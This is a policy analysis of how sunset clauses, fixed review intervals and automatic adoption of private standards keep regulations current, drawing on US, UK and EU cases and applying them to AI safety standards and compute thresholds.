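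The SAFE draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. Limits on capability growth would slow the technology rather than speed up the regulator as a deadline does, so they could narrow the gap even if the standards came late. But if this power is among the measures delayed for 18 months, it would not help during the period when the regulator is furthest behind.

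## Sunset clauses: rules that expire unless renewed

A sunset clause ends a law or rule on a set date unless somebody renews it. The timetables in the bills before Congress would apply only until a regulator published its standards. After that, a sunset clause could stop an outdated AI standard from staying in force for years.

When an agency ignores a statutory deadline, no new rule appears, but when a legislature fails to renew a rule with a sunset clause, the existing rule expires. (A hammer provision also takes effect through inaction, but it adds a rule.) A company that opposes a safety rule therefore gains from delay both while the agency is writing the rule and when it comes up for renewal, so the rule's supporters have to win twice. If the expiring law is itself a ban on regulation, as in several recent AI proposals, delay in renewing it helps the people who want rules.

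Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) also describe clauses under which expiry is not automatic but depends on a decision by the legislature. They found that sunset clauses were in high demand during the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments used them to keep emergency restrictions from lasting longer than necessary.

### The argument for temporary laws

The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended the limit because it would make Congress reconsider the army regularly and give opponents a chance to alert the public. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years. James Madison replied that each expiry would bring instability and factional fighting. Jacob Gersen tells this history in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) and makes the best-known modern case for sunsets.

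Gersen's main argument is that sunset clauses reduce mistakes. A legislature that decides again after three years knows at least as much as it did at the start, and usually more, so it is more likely to choose the right policy. The gain depends on how uncertain the first decision was. If legislators were probably right the first time, an expiry date only makes them pass the law again and gives opponents another chance to end it. The argument fits AI well because nobody writing a rule today can know which dangers will matter in three years. At the latest doubling time, that is long enough for the time horizon to double ten times, roughly a thousandfold increase.

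Fear can also distort a first decision. People tend to overestimate new or vivid risks, and politicians find it hard to resist demands to act. A temporary law lets them respond without committing their successors to an overreaction. Gersen accepts that the opposite error is possible, because the public may have worried too little before the danger appeared. A sunset corrects a law that was too weak only if legislators strengthen it at renewal.

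Companies often know more than legislators about their own products, and Gersen thinks repeated votes encourage them to be honest, because legislators can punish a lobbyist who misled them last time. Start-up investors similarly pay out money in stages and keep the option to stop. Repeated votes could be valuable with AI, where developers hold much of the evidence a regulator needs.

In *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (2015), law professor Sofia Ranchordás addresses the worry that temporary laws leave people unsure of their obligations. Ranchordás argues that some temporary uncertainty may give people more certainty in the long run, because the law keeps up with society. Another article by Ranchordás advises regulators to sometimes wait until a technology is in wide use, and to use "sunrise clauses", which set legal constraints such as safety measures in advance, when a forthcoming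 technology may be dangerous. The advice to wait is less helpful for advanced AI, which is already in wide use and still changing.

### The argument against them

Making a law temporary can distort the evidence of how well it works. Gersen points out that companies may not make costly changes for a rule they expect to disappear. If an AI standard with two years left required developers to build secure testing facilities, some would do the minimum and wait. The standard would then look ineffective, and legislators might drop it. Companies rush to use a temporary benefit before it ends, which makes it look more effective than a permanent one would be. Gersen concludes that sunsets work better when legislators are waiting for outside evidence, such as scientific research, than when they are testing how companies respond. With a safety standard, legislators do some of both.

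Ranchordás (2021) argues in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* that governments often design legal experiments so poorly that nobody can draw sound conclusions from them. An expiry date gives a legislature a reason to review the evidence, but someone has to collect that evidence before the rule expires.

In *Lasting legislation* (2011), Rebecca Kysar argues that problems in the legislative process keep sunsets from delivering the benefits their supporters expect, such as showing Congress a law's full cost at each renewal, and that sunsets harm politics. Kysar also rejects the broader claim that sunsets tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Fagan and Faure (2012), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, find this convincing for tax law but think Kysar applies it too widely. The main facts about a tax break change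 slowly and its beneficiaries lobby hard to keep it, so lawmakers may learn little from a renewal vote, whereas the facts behind an AI standard would have changed a great deal by the time it came up for renewal.

Sunset clauses also shift political effort from enactment to renewal. In Gersen's account, a temporary law is usually easier to pass than a permanent one, and opponents have little reason to attack it shortly before it expires, because they can simply block its renewal. To keep the law past its expiry date, supporters must get a new one through every stage of the legislature. A ten-year law works much like a permanent one in its early years, because the expiry is too far off to affect anyone's plans.

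### What happens on the expiry date

Gersen had no comprehensive count of how temporary laws end, but the examples rule out any simple pattern:

| Temporary US law | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| Bankruptcy Act of 1800, due to last five years | Repealed it after three |
| Independent counsel law, 1978, first term of five years | Renewed it several times, then let it lapse |
| Superfund law on cleaning up toxic sites | Made extensive changes when it renewed the law in 1986 |
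| Tax exclusion for legal services that employers provide | Let it lapse in 1992 |
| Tax credit for hiring certain groups of workers | Extended it despite evidence that it had little effect on hiring |
| Assault weapons ban, 1994, ten years | Let it lapse in 2004 |
| Surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act, due to end in 2005 | Extended them for a few months, then renewed most in March 2006 |

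When a sunset date arrived, Congress sometimes rethought the policy and sometimes only changed the date. The jobs credit is the most worrying case because legislators had the better information a sunset is supposed to provide and renewed the credit anyway.

US states have tried sunsets on a larger scale. After the first state sunset law in 1976, half the states adopted some version, usually to end agencies or regulations that failed a periodic review. Enthusiasm faded within a few years. Reviews took agencies and legislators a lot of time, and the benefits were uncertain. Guido Calabresi, a critic cited by Gersen, thought the reviews had abolished only trivial regulations that would probably have gone anyway. Texas kept its system and since 1977 has abolished about 40 agencies and merged or transferred about 50 more.

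Those reviews mostly asked whether an agency should exist, not whether a technical standard was still accurate. Theodore Lowi, the political scientist who promoted sunset clauses, complained to the Ripon Society that reformers had concentrated on efficiency and short life rather than on improving the laws themselves. A legislature that wants a better AI standard therefore has to say so, because an expiry date can also serve people who want no standard.

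Other governments apply expiry dates to regulations by default. Most Australian federal regulations expire about ten years after registration. South Korean law in principle limits new regulations to five years, though an agency can often meet this requirement by reviewing the regulation instead. Ten years would be much too long for AI, since the time horizon would double 33 times in that period at the latest rate.

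Pressure also built up around an expiry in South Korea, where minimum freight rates for some truck drivers were due to end in December 2022. Drivers went on strike twice that year to keep them, but the rates lapsed on schedule.

A useful law can also lapse because of an unrelated dispute. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets American companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. It expired on September 30, 2025, as the government was about to shut down, and Congress revived it temporarily in November. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that objections to both the law and the federal cybersecurity agency were still helping to delay a long-term renewal in June 2026.

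### Britain's plan to let EU law expire

After leaving the European Union, the United Kingdom kept thousands of EU rules in force as "retained EU law". In September 2022 the government introduced a bill that, as first published, would have revoked two broad classes of this law at the end of 2023, except for anything ministers saved by regulation. Departments would have had about 15 months to decide what to keep.

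Nobody knew how many rules there were, and the government's published count doubled from about 2,400 in mid-2022 to about 4,800 by May 2023. Departments would have had to check about 15 rules every working day to finish all 4,800 in 15 months, and any rule they failed to find would have lapsed without a decision. Critics also objected that the clause gave ministers remarkable power over existing law, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke.

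On May 10, 2023 the government proposed an amendment that replaced the blanket expiry with a list of laws to expire. Tax Journal's *Retained EU law sunset clause shelved* reports that Kemi Badenoch, the minister responsible, explained that officials kept finding more retained law. LexBlog (2023) also cites concerns about legal certainty and the strain on departments. Under the *Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Act 2023*, which became law on June 29, only the roughly 600 listed items would expire. They made up about an eighth of the total, and many were already defunct.

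The government had returned the other seven-eighths to the ordinary default of staying in force unless somebody acted. The list also needed correcting, and ministers, who had until October 31 to remove items from it, saved some that way.

The UK government refused a request from the Scottish Government to keep two provisions on the UK's programme for cutting five air pollutants, according to SPICe Spotlight's *What retained EU law will be revoked by the end of 2023* (2023). It let them expire while officials were still discussing a replacement. The lapse was deliberate, but it created the same kind of gap as an accidental one.

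The threat of expiry probably pushed departments to find out what law they had, which was useful, but it could not give them the staff to review that law. An AI law that made every rule expire on one date would have the same problem on a smaller scale. Legislators could avoid this by naming each rule and spreading out the expiry dates.

### Copyright exemptions that last three years

The US has used expiry dates for a quarter of a century in a much narrower field than AI. In 1998 Congress made it illegal to bypass digital locks on copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. Because the ban could block lawful uses, Congress told the Librarian of Congress to consider exemptions every three years, on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office. When an exemption expires without renewal, the ban applies again, so inaction favours copyright owners.

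The Librarian has completed nine rounds, seven of them on time. The 2006 round ended about a month late. The round due in October 2009 ended nine months late, in July 2010, and the Librarian extended the old exemptions so they would not lapse in the meantime. Seven out of nine is far better than the usual record on statutory deadlines. But the sample is small, and the same office repeats a familiar task each time without having to invent a new kind of test.

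At first, supporters of an exemption had to prove their case again in every round. Since the 2018 round, the Copyright Office has recommended renewal after a short petition if nobody raises serious opposition. This frees staff for new requests, but unopposed exemptions now get little scrutiny, which moves the scheme back towards rules that are permanent by default.

A renewal round can also remove a protection that people rely on. Earlier exemptions let customers unlock their mobile phones to switch networks. In 2012 the Librarian limited this to phones bought before late January 2013, so buyers of newer phones needed their network's permission. More than 100,000 people signed a petition against the change. Congress restored the exemption in August 2014, about 18 months after it ended for new phones.

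A three-year cycle is also slow for AI. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for an exemption to test generative AI systems for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Librarian of Congress refused, on advice that the obstacles they described came mostly from sources other than digital locks, such as companies' terms of use. The researchers can apply again in the round due to finish in October 2027.

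### How short an expiry can be

A shorter expiry would track the technology better, but the agency needs time to renew the rule. In Gersen and O'Connell's later data, significant US rules with a deadline took an average of 487 days from proposal to final rule. At that pace, the agency would have to propose a replacement for a two-year rule about eight months after the rule took effect, with little evidence of how it was working. A one-year rule would expire before the normal procedure could replace it.

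The risk of a gap also accumulates with repeated renewals. If each renewal had the copyright scheme's seven-in-nine chance of finishing on time, a standard would have about a 47% chance of getting through three without a gap ((7/9)³ ≈ 0.47). Letting the agency extend the old rule for a few months, as the Librarian did in 2009, would remove most of that risk.

Another solution is to make expiry depend on an event. *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses* (Gangur, 2025) separates such clauses from those with a fixed date and classifies them mainly by how much legal certainty they give. For example, an AI standard could expire when its replacement takes effect. Companies would never face a gap between standards, but the old standard would stay in force for as long as the agency delayed the new one. The Commission's readiness test for the EU's high-risk rules needed a latest possible date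 because it carried the same risk of delay.

### AI measures with expiry dates

Most of the American AI proposals with an expiry date would restrict regulators rather than developers. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language again, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025).

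The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, had a shorter term. For three years it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while adding federal duties on transparency and audits. States could still have regulated how people use AI. If Congress did nothing when the term ended, states would have regained the power to regulate development, so the sunset was better for them than a permanent ban.

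It favoured them less than it seems, because a temporary ban can be worth nearly as much to companies as a permanent one when a technology moves quickly. Gersen gives a simple way to compare the two. Suppose a law is worth *v* to a company in its first year, and each later year is worth a fraction δ of the year before. With no chance of repeal or renewal, a permanent law is worth *v*/(1 − δ) in total. A law that lasts *n* years is worth a share of that total equal to

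1 − δ^*n*

If δ is 0.95, as in a stable industry, a three-year law is worth about 14% as much as a permanent one. If δ is 0.5, because companies care most about a head start in the next year or two, it is worth about 88% as much. The second figure is only an illustration, but developers in a race probably value the early years much more than later ones.

The ban would also have had effects after it ended. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thinks the draft contained the best federal framework yet proposed for the most advanced AI, but would have done more harm than good as written. The main reason was that the ban would have prevented state laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when risks may be greater and harder to deny. Once it ended, states could have enforced their old laws again, but they would have had to start from scratch on any they had not written. *After the sunset*, an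 article on expired laws, also notes that a temporary law can keep influencing behaviour after it ends.

Bullock also expects courts to read "specifically regulating" broadly enough to cover laws that work mainly by changing how companies develop models. Those laws would include a Texas ban on developing AI to produce illegal deepfakes and a Colorado law that replaced the state's earlier AI Act. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, told Roll Call that the draft would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling.

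The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of this draft, narrowed the block on state laws to transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that nothing tied this block to the new federal duties. If a court struck down the duties, the block could have remained permanently without them. An expiry date would have limited that damage. Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in place, which makes the problem less pressing.

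The July version also put a short expiry on the government's strongest power. The Commerce Secretary could have suspended a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, first for 45 days and then for 90. Each renewal would have required a new finding that the danger continued, so the Secretary would have had to rely on current evidence. But delay would have favoured the developer, because a suspension would have ended if officials were slow to renew it.

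Congress requires OMB to update its guidance on federal use of AI every two years, but that requirement expires after a decade. If Congress does nothing, the guidance can stay in force after that without anyone having to update it.

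## Standards that must be revised at fixed intervals

A legislature can also keep a standard current by ordering the regulator to review it every few years. If the review is late, the old standard stays in force, so companies always have a rule to follow and the rule's supporters do not have to win a vote to keep it. But because a late review has no immediate consequence, an outdated standard can survive for decades, to the benefit of anyone who prefers it. If AI models had outgrown a safety standard, the delay would usually benefit their developers.

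Under most of these laws, the agency must change the standard only if the evidence justifies it, so an agency that finishes its review and keeps the old text has complied.

### Choosing the interval

*Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2021) summarises a study of periodic reviews that Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener of Duke University did for the Administrative Conference of the United States. They found at least 20 US statutes that require a review at fixed intervals, and at least 20 more that call for one "periodically" or "from time to time". Agencies carried out these reviews inconsistently. Interviews with agency staff suggested that a review is more likely when a statute requires it and sets the interval in years. Agencies often lack the staff for reviews, and officials can be reluctant to criticise their own earlier work or to unsettle companies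 that have adapted to a rule.

Legislators rarely explain why they chose one interval over another. ACUS's *Periodic Retrospective Review* (2021), a recommendation that drew on the study, lists seven considerations for choosing an interval. Frequent reviews make sense when the technology or science changes quickly, the agency was unsure of its original estimates, Congress has changed the underlying law, complaints or new evidence build up, or compliance is poor. Longer intervals make sense when reviews take a lot of staff time or when companies have invested on the assumption that the rule will last.

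A simple model shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose each review costs *c*, and the yearly harm from an outdated standard grows by *h* for every year since the last update. With a review every *T* years, the average cost per year is

*c*/*T* + *hT*/2

This is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/*h*). If a standard goes out of date four times as fast, the best interval is half as long. The model treats each review as instant, which is a poor assumption for AI. If the best interval is shorter than a rulemaking takes, the agency has to speed up its procedure before a shorter interval can help.

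A fixed schedule sets the review dates in advance. ACUS describes an alternative in which the agency sets one review date at a time, choosing the next when it finishes each review. An AI regulator could shorten the interval if capabilities grew faster than expected, but a regulator that disliked the standard could choose a distant date. A legislature could prevent this by setting a maximum interval and letting the agency choose a shorter one.

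The agency also has to decide whether the staff who wrote the rule or new staff should review it. The original staff know the rule well, but they have an earlier decision to defend. Bennear and Wiener found that the most successful agencies monitor their rules continuously and don't rush to produce a report by the due date. They name the government's dietary guidelines and the EPA's air quality standards as programmes that work comparatively well. Both have expert advisory committees.

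### Air quality standards, every five years

Even the air quality programme runs far behind schedule. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to review its national standards by the end of 1980 and then every five years. With six pollutants (ozone, particulate matter, nitrogen dioxide, sulfur dioxide, lead and carbon monoxide), 60 reviews were due by the end of 2025. The EPA's timelines for these pollutants, including *Timeline of Ozone National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)*, list 23 decisions since 1980 on the primary standards, which protect health.

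| Pollutant | Decisions since 1980 | Decisions that revised the standard | Latest decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 5 | 3 | Kept, December 2020 |
| Particulate matter | 6 | 5 | Tightened, March 2024 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 4 | 1 | Kept, April 2018 |
| Sulfur dioxide | 3 | 1 | Kept, March 2019 |
| Lead | 2 | 1 | Kept, October 2016 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3 | 0 | Kept, August 2011 |
| All | 23 | 11 | |

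Counting from the original standards of the 1970s, only two of the 23 decisions came within five years of the one before. The median gap was ten years, twice the legal interval. Recent gaps have mostly been shorter, at about five years for ozone and eight for lead. But every standard except the one for particulate matter is now overdue for review, and the carbon monoxide review is more than ten years late.

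In the past, environmental groups sued to get overdue reviews finished. The EPA reviewed the lead standard in 2008 under a court order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Revising the National Ambient Air Quality Standard for Lead* (2010), and a court order also helped to produce the 2013 standard for particulate matter. But *NAAQS* (2026), by the law firm Jenner & Block, found in April that nobody was suing over the five overdue reviews. Environmental groups preferred the old standards to the decisions they expected from the present administration. Outside groups therefore enforce a review date only when they expect to gain from the result.

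An agency can also meet the interval by reviewing less thoroughly. In 2018 the EPA announced ways to speed up its air quality reviews and disbanded a scientific panel that had advised its staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards* (2020). The agency issued its ozone decision in December 2020, only two months after the five-year deadline. It kept the standard for particulate matter that same month, but under a new administration it cut the main annual limit from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre in 2024.

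Waiting for the best evidence delays revisions. In one review of the particulate standard, the EPA extended the comment period by 11 months because of the volume of comments. In others it waited for new research, then had to repeat reviews and comment periods to consider the results. An AI regulator would face this problem constantly, because new test results would arrive throughout every review. It would need a cut-off date for evidence and would have to leave anything later for the next review.

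A revised standard can also take years to affect anyone. After the 2024 revision, the EPA had two years to identify the areas that exceeded the new soot limit. It missed that deadline and instead asked a federal appeals court to strike down the limit, which the court refused to do in June 2026 (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*). The agency now has until early 2027 to identify the areas (Silva, 2026, *EPA violated key soot standard in Clean Air Act, court rules*).

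The EPA's record on other reviews is no better. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty* examined more than 1,000 Clean Air Act deadlines and found that the agency missed 84% of them. Rules for whole industries, which the EPA must review every eight years, were 7.8 years late on average. The institute campaigns against regulation and wanted to make the EPA look bad, but its 84% figure is close to the 89% that GAO found in 2005.

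A 2017 U.S. House bill that never became law would have lengthened the interval for reviewing air quality standards from five years to ten. Ten years would have matched the EPA's usual pace, but agencies tend to miss long deadlines as well as short ones, so the change might have produced even longer gaps between reviews.

### Appliance efficiency standards, about every six years

The Department of Energy sets minimum efficiency standards for products such as refrigerators, water heaters and electric motors. Congress originally wrote many of the first standards itself and set dates for the department to update them, usually twice, about five years apart. GAO's *Energy Efficiency* (2007) found that the department had missed all 34 deadlines that had passed. It had issued 11 of the rules late and had not issued the other 23, with delays ranging from two months to 15 years.

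GAO could not establish the cause of the delays because the department did not record how long each stage of its rulemaking took. Department officials disagreed with each other about the cause. GAO's panel of 33 specialists blamed slow legal reviews, too little money and a lack of priority, while the department, in its report to Congress, also blamed an overambitious schedule. The department's plan for catching up increased the workload sixfold with only slightly more resources.

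In 2007, Congress changed the law to give the department six years after each final rule either to propose a new standard or to publish a finding that none is needed. The department must issue a final rule within two years of a proposal, so a product can legally go eight years between standards. If the department finds that no change is needed, it must look again within three years. This three-year review would be useful to copy for AI, because a decision to leave a standard alone is the one most likely to go out of date unnoticed.

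The new interval did not stop the delays. Between 2016 and 2020 the department missed deadlines for 20 products, according to NRDC, an environmental group that sued over them. NRDC and others filed one suit in October 2020, and 14 states, New York City and the District of Columbia filed another, according to the Climate Litigation Database. The suits covered 25 products. In September 2022, when some reviews were up to six years late, a court approved an agreement between the two sides that set dates from June 2023 to November 2024 for the 20 products still overdue.

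Some of the resulting standards are still in dispute. According to Law360's *High Court Reopens Review Of DOE Furnace Efficiency Rules*, in June 2026 the Supreme Court vacated a ruling that had upheld new standards for furnaces and water heaters. It told the lower court to reconsider because the administration intends to revise the standards. In *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (2026), the Department of Energy announced a proposal to rewrite the procedure for setting all such standards.

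### Media ownership rules, every four years

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limits how many television and radio stations one company can own in the same area. In 1996 Congress told it to review these limits every two years, and in 2004 changed the interval to four years. The FCC combined the review due in 2010 with the next one and completed both in August 2016. It finished the 2018 review in December 2023, a year after the 2022 review had begun, and did not publish proposals in the 2022 review until September 2025.

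In 1975 the FCC barred companies from owning both a daily newspaper and a broadcast station in the same area. It concluded in 2003 that a blanket ban no longer served the public, but its replacement rules failed in court and later reviews ran late, so a rule that the FCC itself thought too strict stayed in force. The FCC repealed the ban in 2017, an appeals court revived it in 2019, and the Supreme Court upheld the repeal in 2021. By then the internet had taken much of the advertising that once made local newspapers powerful.

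The wording of a review duty can also limit whether an agency may tighten or loosen a standard. Congress told the FCC to repeal or modify any ownership rule that no longer served the public interest, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court held that the FCC could use the review only to loosen its rules. For appliances, Congress barred the Department of Energy from setting a standard weaker than the existing one. An agency that sets standards for AI models would need to be able to both tighten and loosen them, because it would have to add new tests and drop those that no longer measure anything.

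### Reviews that agencies skip

Agencies do even worse when nobody is likely to sue. The Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires them to review, within ten years, rules that significantly affect many small businesses. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours lighter regulation, reports that the Department of Health and Human Services could identify only three regulations it had finalised in response to these reviews in a decade. The department estimated that it had never edited 85% of its regulations from before 1990.

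In January 2021 the department tried to force itself to do the reviews by issuing a rule under which most of its regulations would expire if it failed to review them on time. The next administration withdrew the rule in 2022, before it took effect. The threat of expiry would have given officials a strong reason to do the reviews, but a department with thousands of regulations could easily have let a useful one lapse by accident, as British officials feared with retained EU law.

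British law also has a general review duty. A 2015 act normally requires ministers who regulate businesses through secondary legislation to include a commitment to review the rules within five years. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the government's impact assessments, has complained that departments leave many of these reviews undone.

The European Commission can be more punctual when a law names the date and the subject is prominent. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, required a report by May 25, 2020 and every four years after that. The Commission published the first on June 24, 2020, one month late, and the second on July 25, 2024, two months late. It did not propose to rewrite the law in either report. A report is easier to produce than a new standard, so these two cases are weak evidence of how quickly the Commission could revise a technical rule.

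### What reviews change and what delay costs

The EPA revised the standard in 11 of its 23 air quality decisions (48%). That share is high compared with the three regulations the health department could name, and it suggests that serious reviews often lead to changes. It probably overstates how often punctual reviews would do so, because environmental groups sued mainly where they expected a stricter standard, and because ten years of new research gives an agency more reason to act than five. The share also varies widely by pollutant, from five of six decisions for particulate matter to none of three for carbon monoxide.

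In the other 12 decisions, the EPA kept the old standard, so the delays did little harm if it judged the evidence correctly. The 2011 decision on carbon monoxide, for example, came after 17 years and left the standard unchanged. Delay does more harm when a review leads to a revision, but an agency cannot know which reviews will do so until it completes them.

The largest measured cost of delay comes from late appliance standards. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research centre, estimated that delays to standards for four product types would cost the United States at least $28 billion in lost energy savings by 2030. That is about 22% of the $125 billion that the Energy Department expected consumers to save by then from all the standards it had issued. GAO's panel also warned that uncertainty made planning harder for manufacturers and utilities, and that states might start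 to set their own standards.

NRDC's *DOE Must Implement Delayed Efficiency Standards* gives a much larger figure: updating the 20 overdue standards would lower utility bills by about $650 billion through 2050. These are the savings from updating the standards at all, so a delay of a few years would lose only part of them. The figure also does not subtract the higher prices that buyers may pay for efficient products.

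The lead standard is the clearest example for air pollution. The EPA set it in 1978, left it unchanged for 30 years, then cut the limit by 90%. If the new limit was right, the old one had been ten times too high for an unknown part of that time. The phase-out of leaded petrol had already removed most lead from the air, so the delay probably did less harm than the cut suggests. People living near smelters and similar plants had the most to gain from an earlier review.

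Nobody can estimate the harm from a late AI review the way engineers can calculate the electricity that an old refrigerator wastes, because the harm from an outdated safety test may be nothing for years and then very large.

### Updating a standard without a full rulemaking

Even a punctual agency takes a long time to revise a standard by notice and comment. Congress found a faster method for infant products such as cots and high chairs. In 2008 it ordered the Consumer Product Safety Commission to turn private safety standards for these products into binding rules, making them stricter where that would reduce the risk of injury. Most of the private standards come from ASTM International, whose committees include manufacturers, testing laboratories and consumer advocates.

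A 2011 amendment covers what happens when the private body later revises its standard:

1. The private body notifies the Commission of the revision.
2. The Commission has 90 days to reject it, on the ground that it does not improve the product's safety.
3. If the Commission does not reject it, the revision becomes the legal standard 180 days after the notice, unless the Commission sets a later date.

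Under the amendment, the new standard takes effect if the agency does nothing, so delay no longer keeps the old standard in place. At the latest rate, AI time horizons would double between one and two times in 180 days, compared with more than four times between the proposal and final version of an average significant US rule. The 180 days don't include the time the private committee spends on the revision.

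The Energy Department has a weaker version of this system for some industrial equipment. When ASHRAE, a society of heating and cooling engineers, changes its model standard, the department must either adopt the change or justify a stricter standard of its own. GAO found that the department was up to date on five of the six categories under this system, but had missed all 34 of its ordinary deadlines. Six categories are too few to prove that the method caused the difference. The rules were also easier to adopt because the engineers had done much of the technical work and the industry had already given its views.

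The main objection is that automatic adoption lets a private group make law. Companies on the committee may write requirements that suit their own products, and the public does not get the usual chance to comment to the government before a revision becomes binding. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. People may also have to pay to read the law, because private bodies sell their standards. A mother who wanted free access to the standard for infant bath seats sued the Commission, but in 2021 the court dismissed her case because she filed too late.

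Defenders reply that the government still has the final say, because the Commission chose which private standard to adopt and can block any revision that does not make the product safer. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court accepted that a private company could help run a federal subsidy programme because the FCC remained in charge. But the Commission's control depends on its ability to check each revision. With 90 days and too few staff, it may let a revision take effect without anyone having read it, and it may find it hard to judge a revision that trades one safety feature for another.

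Courts are also strict about shortcuts that Congress has not clearly authorised. In August 2026 an appeals court struck down efficiency standards for stoves and ovens because the Energy Department had improperly bypassed public comment, according to KSL's *US appeals court voids Biden-era efficiency rule for stoves, ovens*. The department had based the rule on an agreement between manufacturers and efficiency campaigners. A legislature that wants automatic updates to an AI standard would therefore need to write the procedure into the statute, as Congress did for infant products.

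The method also depends on a private body revising its standards promptly. The committee writing European standards for AI took so long over the first versions that lawmakers postponed the rules that depended on them. The leading AI developers are also few, rich and better informed than anyone else on a committee, so they would find it easier than makers of high chairs to control the resulting standards. ACUS recommends that agencies relying on private standards arrange to be notified of every revision and then consider adopting it, which is safer but slower.

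### Review duties in AI laws

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets several review duties on very different timetables. One requires the Commission to assess every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, and to send its findings to Parliament and the Council. The Act took effect in August 2024, so the first assessment was due around August 2025. The Commission published one in May 2026. Unless it had completed an earlier assessment without publishing it, it missed the first yearly deadline.

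In that assessment, the Commission identified the gap on non-consensual sexual images that lawmakers closed a month later through the Digital Omnibus. They acted so quickly only because they were already negotiating that law. The banned list can normally change only through new legislation, which takes years. The high-risk list is easier to update because the Commission can add a use itself. The change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

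Other parts of the Act have long intervals or none. The Commission must report on how well the system of supervision works by August 2028 and on the Act as a whole by August 2029, and repeat each report every four years. At the latest doubling time, AI time horizons would double about 17 times in the five years before the first full review. The Commission must also adjust the computing threshold for the most powerful models, now 10^25 training operations, "when necessary". The AI Office must encourage updates to codes of practice "as appropriate". Bennear and Wiener found that agencies are less likely to act on such vague wording.

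California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. The yearly review matters because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a model below the threshold may soon match the models that legislators had in mind.

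| Review duty | Interval | First due | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU lists of banned practices and high-risk uses | Every year | August 2025 | Findings published in May 2026 |
| EU system of supervision | Every four years | August 2028 | Not yet due |
| EU AI Act as a whole | Every four years | August 2029 | Not yet due |
| EU computing threshold | "When necessary" | No date | No deadline to miss |
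| EU codes of practice | "As appropriate" | No date | No deadline to miss |
| US guidance on federal use of AI | Every two years for a decade | March 2026 | Revised early, in April 2025 |
| California definitions | Every year | January 1, 2027 | Not yet due |

Only two of these duties have come due, and a change of president prompted the early US revision, so there is too little evidence to tell whether AI reviews happen on time.

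California's department can only recommend changes, and the legislature has to pass them. A bill that follows the January 2027 recommendations would normally take effect on January 1, 2028. Even if the review is on time, the new definitions would lag the evidence by a year, long enough for time horizons to grow about tenfold. Legislators could shorten the wait by letting the department change the definitions itself within set limits, as the EU allows the Commission to do with the high-risk list.

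## Applying the evidence to a standard for advanced AI models

The EU and California both decide which developers have extra safety duties partly by how much computation a developer used to train a model. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in California. Lawmakers expected both numbers to go out of date and provided for changing them, so they are a good test of how a review schedule would work for advanced AI.

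EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains. California counts the computation used in the original training run and in any later training, such as fine-tuning, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Computation is a convenient test because it is easy to count and correlates with capability. But *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends using it only as an initial filter to identify models that need a closer look.

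### How a computing threshold ages

*The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about 25 months at the slowest of these rates and in about seven months at the fastest. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* uses a slower historical rate, a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, at which the same change would take almost four and a half years. The think tank still concludes that California will have to update its law repeatedly.

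In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), another think tank, pointed out that California's threshold would not capture the latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Yet US government tests had found these models far easier to hijack or jailbreak (talk out of their safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The computation used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months. In March 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* placed 10^25 operations at the frontier and 10^26 above it. By December 2026, leading models were trained with roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and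 81 will exceed 10^26.

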